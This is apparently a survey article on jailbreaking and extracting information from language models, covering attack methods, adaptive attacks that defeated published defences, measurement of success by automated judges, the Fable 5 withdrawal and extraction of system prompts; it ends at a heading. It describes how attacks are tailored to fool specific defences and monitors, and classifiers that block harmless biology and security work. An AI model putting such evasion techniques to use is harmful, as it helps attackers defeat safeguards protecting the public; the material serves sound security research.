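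Someone who invents attacks by hand needs a chat box and time. The quickest attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took Struppek and colleagues about 15 minutes, because a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. An attack based on a made-up identity with special authorisation took them 45 minutes to develop, and one that put a forged safety assessment at the start of the model's reply took 150 minutes. Better-defended models take longer. Davies reports that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although his team could still break every system it tested.

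Most people who try to bypass a model's guardrails fail. On Gray Swan's public arena, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, got a model to break its rules, and 2.8% of the messages worked. A large group can still be very effective. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, more than 500 human contestants together broke every scenario, while an automated search broke 69%, though this compares a crowd with one program.

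**Gradient search.** Zou and colleagues' suffix search needs a model's weights, because it uses the gradient to choose which tokens to swap. At each step, the program tries a batch of swaps and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues put the search at 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, for a suffix of about 20 tokens. They consider gradient methods unreliable on language models, because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in ways the gradient doesn't predict. Once found, a suffix that transfers to other models can be reused with almost no further computation.

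In methods such as PAIR and TAP, both from 2023, a second language model writes an attack, receives the target's reply and revises its attempt. This requires only query access and a helper model. Xu and colleagues note that changing whole prompts takes fewer queries and less computing than changing single tokens. Nasr and colleagues used two stronger versions. One keeps a population of attacks and has a model suggest mutations of the best ones, and the other trains the attacker model by reinforcement learning. Both learn faster from a graded score than from a refusal alone. They also produce many failed attempts, which a company may notice if it reviews its logs.

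**Recombination.** FAR.AI's method needs no feedback from the target while building attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 prompt parts, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them to work with any request. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, for example inside a document with gaps for the model to fill. Another 21 add support, such as a persona or an appeal to authority, 17 transform the text or turn it into an image, and 6 are follow-up messages. A program can combine them in more than 100 million ways. It uses at most one transformation at a time because models often can't understand text that has gone through several.

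### Defences that failed once the attack adapted

Researchers usually test a new defence against attacks that already exist. Nasr and colleagues argue that such tests reveal little, because a real attacker learns how the defence works and changes the attack. They adapted an attack to each of 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

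| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
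| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a different task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

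The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker switched it to, which was about the same as an undefended model's. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%.

The successful attacks show why the fixed tests were misleading. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. The adapted attacks presented the malicious task as something the model had to do first to complete that request, so repeating it didn't stop them. MELON runs the model a second time, asking it only to summarise the material, and treats any actions that occur in both runs as caused by the material. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the model isn't summarising.

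Training on a fixed collection of attacks failed in the same way. Nasr and colleagues point to the earlier work on images, where training on attacks gave real protection only if the attacks kept improving during training. Guo and colleagues used attacks that kept improving when they trained GPT-5-Mini.

Stacking several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. This result depends on the automated search seeing each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would have no reason to show its users. Human contestants, who had limited feedback, still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still worth using against unsophisticated attackers.

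They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computation that would take. That is the right test for a defence presented as solving the problem, but a company that already expects some attacks to succeed also needs to know how much computation they require.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tried to measure what it takes to bypass guardrails. They tested each company's complete system through its commercial interface, including any filters and monitors. They counted a technique as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in any of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

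Each domain had 72 requests. Half stated a harmful purpose openly, and the other half asked for technical details with hardly any legitimate use. Running every technique on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three rounds. Techniques that worked on at least 4 of 8 requests advanced to 24 new ones, and those that worked on at least half of the 24 advanced to all 72, where they needed 54 successes. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of their 67 parts, then 500 put together by an experienced red teamer.

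| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a larger difference than the raw counts suggest, because the expert's list was half as long. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found. Across the ten model-domain pairs for these two systems, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93.

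The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random tries all fail, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker using this method would therefore probably have to spend at least $14,000, and might never succeed.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested, which is a stronger claim than the technical report makes. In the technical report, a jailbreak needs to be universal in only one domain to count, and jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in just one. Both documents say that the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing systems than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

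Compared with 600 human labels, the automated judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If they missed that share of every technique's successes, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Hundreds of techniques reached that score, so the miss rate probably varied between techniques. Even so, the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high. The judges didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

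The most important limit is that Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to its target, because such searches cost too much to run on this scale. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems, and adaptive attacks broke the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. The leaderboard is good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted ready-made attacks that worked on their competitors, but it doesn't show how they would do against someone who studied them for a month. The threshold also hides partial failures, since a technique that reliably worked on a third of a domain's requests wouldn't appear in the results.

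The gap between the systems is informative despite these limits. Timm and colleagues attribute it to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, although an outside test can't show which layer stopped an attack. Greater intelligence doesn't seem to explain the gap. Davies found only a weak relation between models' scores on capability tests and their resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Newer versions aren't always safer either. Among the expert's combinations, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many or more in every other domain.

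Gray Swan's tracker has more recent figures, which give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from the same month, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. OpenAI's system is again harder to break, but these single-attempt rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's prices for universal jailbreaks.

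### The safety margin

Many requests fall close to the line a classifier has to draw between harmful and harmless. The same question about a flaw in a program could come from someone fixing it or from someone trying to break in. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this range of requests the safety margin. The classifiers may then still block a harmful request that an attacker has disguised to look slightly more innocent. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release.

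Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past this line they reach. A minor jailbreak gets answers to borderline requests, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, but no clearly harmful answers. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. FAR.AI measured something close to a universal jailbreak with its three-quarters threshold.

As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor, including the one that led to the model's temporary withdrawal that month. Anthropic both sets the limit for what counts as minor and judges whether a jailbreak exceeded it, so the label is more credible when outsiders have examined the case. Anthropic expected people to find some narrow harmful jailbreaks, and it thinks making any model completely resistant is probably impossible.

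The margin also blocks harmless questions, and because attackers are rare, these far outnumber the harmful ones it blocks. If one in 10,000 questions about biology comes from someone planning harm, a classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will block about 500 harmless questions for every harmful one. Widening the margin to catch the last 1% could block hundreds more harmless questions.

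Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People who wanted help with lab results or homework got an answer from a weaker model. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer such switches in its tests. This relative figure doesn't show what share of biology questions the classifier still blocks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 was unusable for professional biology and drug development.

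Anthropic said it was blocking a large fraction of low-risk cybersecurity requests, such as scans of publicly accessible systems. A new classifier stopped the minor jailbreak behind the June withdrawal in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Other defences have similar drawbacks. Hong and colleagues found that some made models worse at harmless tasks, and that a defence could turn a safe reply into a harmful one.

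An attack success rate can't rank systems by itself, because a system that refused everything would have a perfect score. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers. The index gives more weight to refusals because it covers harms that almost everyone condemns. A hospital choosing a model to explain lab results might reasonably want the opposite weighting. For models with downloadable weights, the index leaves out any separate classifiers, since an attacker who runs such a model can choose not to install them.

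## Eliciting harmful outputs and judging the harm

Suppose the forger gets the lender's assistant to write a pay slip, but the tax on it is higher than the salary. A tester would record a successful bypass because the assistant broke its rule against forging documents, even though no loan officer would accept the slip. Another customer then asks which figures on a pay slip the lender checks against other records. The assistant answers in full, as it would for any applicant. The customer uses the answer to make a convincing forgery by hand, so this exchange does more harm than the first even though it bypassed no guardrail.

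Most tests measure only how often a model complies. To assess harm, testers have to choose categories of harm, write base prompts for each, collect the model's outputs, have a judge decide which outputs count as harmful, and estimate the damage those could do. If the base prompts are harmless, the test can't assess harm, however accurate the judge is.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate what testers want to know from the tools they use to find out. For attacks that get one try, the quantity of interest is the true probability of success:

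$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(\tau(P));\,P) = 1\,\right]$$

$P$ is a base prompt drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the whole range of harmful requests that concern the tester. The attack $\tau$ rewrites the prompt, and $L$ is the system that replies. The ideal standard $s$ gives 1 whenever the reply really is the forbidden behaviour. It compares the reply with the base prompt rather than the rewritten one because the attacker still wants an answer to the original request. Testers have neither $\mathcal{D}$ nor $s$, so they use a list of prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge in place of $s$, and both can be poor substitutes.

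### Requests that would harm no one

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft examined 160 base prompts from a benchmark by Chu and colleagues, later named JailbreakRadar. Chu and colleagues had written each prompt to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Yet when they sent the prompts without any attack, 31% to 52% succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. The models may have been very unsafe, but it may also be that some of the prompts weren't harmful. For example, one prompt about adult content asks how the subscription model of adult websites works.

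Chouldechova and colleagues compared the benchmark's ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's policy, which banned campaigning, lobbying and campaign material aimed at particular groups. Complying would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt. Seven cases were borderline and two were not violations.

The one clear violation is a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3, a model from Meta, refused. Most of the borderline prompts begin with "Can you", so a model could reasonably take them as questions about its abilities. They also leave out details such as the campaign or the voters. In response to one request for persuasive phone scripts, Llama 3 wrote a bland greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and office.

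These counts depend on judgement too. OpenAI's policy also forbade "facilitating" political campaigning, and a strict reader might count general advice on building a lobbying tool as a violation. Even so, the results undermine Chu and colleagues' conclusion from their benchmark that attacks succeeded most often in the political activities category, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model can appear most vulnerable in one category simply because that category's prompts are the mildest.

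Comparing rates between categories is risky even when every prompt is harmful, because nobody has calibrated how difficult the prompts are. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They think a comparison would make sense if each category's prompts came from real users, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of harm occurs in practice.

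The mix of categories also affects a model's overall score. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. The subcategories range from 28 to 599 requests, so the large ones count for more in the overall average. On phishing and ransomware, attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and never against the newer Fable 5.1. On psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three, with an attack success rate of 45.6%. Fable 5 did best overall but worst on misinformation, at 21.7%. An operator worried mainly about ransomware would therefore choose a different model from one worried about manipulation.

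### Answers that don't answer

A jailbroken model may agree to a request and then produce nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), by Souly and colleagues, calls these empty jailbreaks. Its judge scores each reply on whether the model refused, how specific the answer is and how convincing it is, so agreeing to the request isn't enough to earn a high score.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested StrongREJECT and seven other ways of judging in *JailMeter*. They ran 11 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and removed replies that contained refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". People then labelled 330 of the remaining replies, counting a success only when the model had understood the original request and answered it completely. Only 73 replies, or 22%, met this standard.

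The table compares some of the judges with the human labels. The first column of figures is calculated from the precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report.

| Judge | Replies it counted as successes | Real successes it found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 99% | 29% |
| PastTense | 42% | 75% | 69% |
| HarmBench | 34% | 81% | 80% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 95% | 97% |
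| StrongREJECT | 8% | 26% | 81% |
| I-FSJ | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The same attack could therefore appear to work almost always or never, depending on the judge. JailbreakRadar's judge tends to count any agreement as a success, which further inflates success rates already raised by the benchmark's mild prompts. StrongREJECT's judge excludes most empty successes but also misses about three quarters of the real ones. Accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a judge. I-FSJ's judge, which relies on a safety classifier from Meta, was 78% accurate despite labelling every reply a failure, because 78% of the replies were failures.

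JailMeter, Huang and colleagues' judge, first splits a reply into pieces and extracts those that bear on the original question. Two further steps score the extract for relevance and brevity and send it back for revision until the combined score stops improving. The final step receives only the extract, without the role-play and padding that the jailbreak introduced. With the same underlying model, accuracy was 88% for the final step alone and 97% for the full process, which is good evidence that the extra material misleads judges. However, the human labels use the definition of success that JailMeter was designed for, while some of the other judges were designed to detect policy violations, so the comparison between judges favours JailMeter.

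The unhelpful replies often came from attacks that changed the meaning of the request. This can happen when a method restates a request, breaks it into parts or revises it many times, and the model then answers a question the attacker didn't need answered. When Huang and colleagues retested the 11 methods on 12 models, some methods had much lower success rates than their inventors had reported.

A jailbreak can also make a model less accurate. This is hard to measure on dangerous subjects, because few testers can check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Huang and colleagues report that *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić et al., 2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then checking whether a jailbreak recovered correct answers. They object that such questions may not represent what malicious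 users ask.

Hong and colleagues, and later Huang and colleagues, found that less capable models often fail to carry out complicated jailbreaks, so the share of useless replies may be lower on the strongest models.

### How a judge's errors change the score

The effect of a judge's mistakes on a measured success rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of attacks really succeed. The judge correctly flags some proportion of these, its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some proportion of the failures, its false positive rate (FPR). The failures make up $1-\alpha$ of the attacks, so the expected measured rate is

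$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attacks on each system, and 500 really succeed on each. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so it flags 380 successes and 80 failures, for a measured rate of 46%. On the second, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so it flags 450 successes and 150 failures, for a measured rate of 60%. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, and a tester who knew only that would wrongly conclude that the second system was easier to attack.

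If the tester has people label a sample of replies from each system, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for the second. The correction needs separate error rates for each system, which studies rarely report.

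False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are on the best-defended models. Timm and colleagues' judges at FAR.AI had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of successes. At those rates, a system with a true success rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 3%, and one with a true rate of 50% would have a measured rate of about 39%. The judges would overstate true rates below about 9% and understate those above it, making strong and weak systems look more alike than they are.

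Chouldechova and colleagues give examples of judges whose errors vary between models. In one earlier study, two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on a language model put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Errors can also depend on the attack technique, because suffixes of random characters sometimes produce confused replies that judges count as successes.

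Testers still use judges whose accuracy nobody has checked. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the main judge is a small language model that sorts replies into harmful, partly harmful, refused and confused. Once they had the judge's results, the researchers decided to count partly harmful replies as successes. They had not yet compared either of their judges with human labels. They disclose all this, so readers can decide how far to trust the figures.

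### A panel of five models

Franco tried to reduce errors by using several judges. During the attacks, one model scored the replies and flagged apparent successes. Five models from different companies then reviewed these replies, and a reply counted only if at least four of them judged it harmful. The panel rejected 84.5% of the flagged replies in one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, but only 6.2% in one set on Fable 5.1. It could remove false positives but couldn't recover successes that the first model had missed, because it reviewed only flagged replies.

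Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter than the other four judges. It confirmed 20.0% of the 6,840 flagged attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% and the other three confirmed between 58.3% and 66.0%. Because Gemini rejected so many, a reply usually needed the votes of all four other judges.

Franco published the success rates at every possible threshold for the two kinds of attack that all three models faced: a search that revises its prompts after seeing the replies, and a single persuasive rewording.

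| Model | 1 vote needed | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | All 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the hardest to attack at every threshold. Opus 4.8 was the easiest when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 was the easiest when three or more were necessary. Bias in the panel could change the gaps between models. Franco argues that it doesn't, because the same five judges reviewed all of them, but Chouldechova and colleagues show with an example that one judge can make different errors on different systems. In the table, raising the requirement from four votes to five cut Opus 4.8's rate by 76% but Fable 5.1's by only 50%. The strictest judge may have misread Opus 4.8's replies more often, or those replies may have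 been milder. Human labels could settle which, but nobody has audited the results on a large scale. Franco also attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which may account for part of its higher rate.

Refusals complicate the comparison further, because an empty reply can't be harmful and Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded at similar rates on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), but persuasion still worked much better on Opus 4.8 (3.1% compared with 0.7%). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against the search came largely from declining to reply. That is probably right, but the two models may have replied to different requests, so these rates are not directly comparable. Declining to reply still counts as protection for someone deploying the model.

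Franco read a random sample of replies from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then supplied what the attacker had asked for. One began with a refusal to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics "to recognise". A judge that looks for refusal phrases would count this reply as safe. Huang and colleagues' filter for apologies may have removed similar cases from their test.

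Franco treats such replies as real jailbreaks. But a list of warning signs can also help victims, and an abuser could probably find a similar list in a library. Even if a panel agrees that a reply is harmful, that doesn't establish that the reply gave anyone something they didn't already have.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Capability gain is what a successful attack gives someone beyond the tools and information they already have. In June 2026, two of the world's most capable models went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement about capability gain.

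Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and the government hadn't objected.

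Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

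Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls that barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and some Anthropic staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

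The two sides agreed that Amazon had found a bypass but disagreed about how serious it was. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration feared hostile actors could use jailbreaks to misuse the models. Anthropic told officials that the technique was simple and that other models could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

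Anthropic then tested its claim and found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

This is strong evidence that Amazon's particular findings gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Anthropic didn't explain how much guidance the other models received, and finding a flaw is easier for someone who already knows where to look. A prompt that produced routine results in Amazon's tests might have produced more serious ones on harder targets. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, although it reports that government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and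 agreed that they were extremely strong.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic argued that the episode had shown the need for a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, developers can't agree on which reports to deal with first, and governments have no standard for when to step in. Days after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to the forged pay slip. It scores a jailbreak on four axes.

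| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

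Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a security expert or only a novice, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting. Capability gain also falls if the model mixes a few working exploits with many useless ones, since the attacker then needs the expertise to tell them apart.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the four scores are added to give a provisional level from 0 to 4: informational, low, medium, high or critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the provisional level, for instance if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

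Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a common piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and rated above CJS-0. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak rates only CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

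If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon's finding would probably also be CJS-0, because weaker models count among the available tools. The two sides could then have used the scale in June to focus their investigation on whether anyone could get the same results without Fable 5.

It makes sense to compare a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have when deciding how urgently to fix it. But the jailbreak's score then depends partly on how well other companies protect their models. Fable 5 withstood the tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but two rivals didn't. If a rival with weak safeguards becomes as capable as Fable 5, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what attackers can already do, and the jailbreak's score falls. Every developer could then correctly rate its own jailbreaks as minor even though attackers had more dangerous help than before.

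Adding the scores could also give a well-known trick with a small capability gain a higher total than a secret one with a large gain. Reviewers could raise the secret trick's score but couldn't lower the well-known trick's score.

### Who decides the score

The floor rule stops a developer from lowering a level after scoring, but someone still has to choose the scores. The score for capability gain matters most because a zero ends the process, and capability gain was also what Anthropic and the government disagreed about. A developer that scores its own product has a reason to find the gain small.

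Outside researchers already complain about this kind of control. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act on any particular finding. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, and so has better access than most. Among developers of the most advanced models, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

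Developers have good reasons to take part. They can reproduce an attack on the real system and check their logs for others who have used it, which an outsider usually can't. Involving Amazon, which had reported the June jailbreak, also helps protect the draft from a single company's interests. However, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell AI services, and a scale that rated jailbreaks leniently could benefit all of them.

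In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed another industry scale, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as reported by Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* suggests that AI developers learn from two decades of experience with CVSS and two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it, which are separate questions from how severe the flaw is.

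*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would take the task away from developers. It objects that a handful of companies write their own standards with almost no oversight. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish hazard levels for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would have its own required safeguards. The levels would apply to models, so the government would still need a way to rate individual jailbreaks. It would also need to explain its ratings better than it explained the export controls it imposed in June. It imposed those within a day of Amazon's call and, according to the Anthropic source, didn't tell the company what the threat was.

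## Extracting hidden information

Someone trying to extract hidden information wants a particular fact, so a fluent and detailed reply is useless if the fact is wrong. Only a lender's assistant can reveal that the lender's approval threshold is 2,400 euros a month, for example, whereas many models could help someone forge a pay slip. Researchers have studied this goal much less than jailbreaking. Of the 932 papers that Iyer and colleagues searched, 712 mention jailbreaking attacks and 55 mention attacks that disclose information.

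### Where the information is

The threshold is in the system prompt, which is part of the assistant's context. The context may also contain private data, such as a customer's bank statement. The model needs this text to do its job and can repeat any of it. An instruction to keep the threshold secret only makes the model less likely to reveal it. An extracted system prompt helps with later attacks and could also let a competitor copy the product, since a company that rents someone else's model may have added little except the prompt. Leaked private data harms the people it describes. Thieves can also cause such leaks by putting instructions in web pages that the assistant reads.

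Other information is stored in the model's weights. During training, a model memorises some passages closely enough to reproduce them word for word. Because it has learned to predict the next token, a prompt containing the start of a memorised passage may lead it to produce the rest. The tester might obtain someone's personal data, which violates that person's privacy, or a chapter of a novel, which exposes the developer to a copyright claim.

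Some companies hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or show users only a summary. This reasoning is text in the model's context while it writes its answer, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. A tester could learn from it why the model refused a request, and a competitor could use it to train another model. But the model may instead write a new, tidier account of its reasoning, and only the company can compare that account with the original.

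A model may also have learned in training to conceal information or an aim. The model has to represent this internally to act on it, and training against disclosure may not cover every way of asking about it. In this case the tester may well work for the developer, and a leak is useful because it exposes a problem before the model causes harm.

### Telling a secret from an invention

An assistant asked for the threshold may invent a plausible figure, such as 2,000 euros. The lender can check the answer against the original prompt. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to make this comparison. The strictest requires an exact match, and the loosest converts both texts into vectors and measures how similar their meanings are. On the loosest measure, a copy of the lender's prompt with 2,000 in place of 2,400 would probably score as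 nearly identical, even though the one valuable figure in it is wrong. The paper also describes functional theft, where the attacker writes a different prompt that makes a model behave the same way. Testers judge this by comparing the two prompts' outputs.

An outsider who can't see the original prompt can ask for its contents in many ways, each time in a new conversation, and compare the answers. Invented details tend to change between attempts, but agreement is weak evidence when the model would make the same guess every time. For example, an assistant with no threshold in its prompt might keep answering 2,000 because it is a round, believable number. Repeating the question within one conversation gives even weaker evidence, since the model can copy its earlier answer.

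A tester who controls the system can plant a marker, a string that nobody could guess. Eight random letters and digits have 36⁸ possible combinations, or about 2.8 trillion, so a reply that contains the right one is almost certainly a leak. Xia and colleagues describe two public contests that used this check. In the online game Tensor Trust, from which researchers collected 2,326 extraction attacks, an attack succeeded if the model revealed an access code from its system prompt. HackAPrompt used a secret key in the same way. However, this check only detects leaks of the marker itself, so it would miss a reply in which the lender's assistant revealed the threshold but not the code.

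Testers identify memorised text mainly by the length of an exact match. Any good model can finish a common phrase, but each additional matching token makes coincidence less likely. If a model gave each token of an unfamiliar passage a probability of one half, it would match ten tokens about once in 1,000 attempts and fifty tokens about once in a quadrillion.

### System prompts

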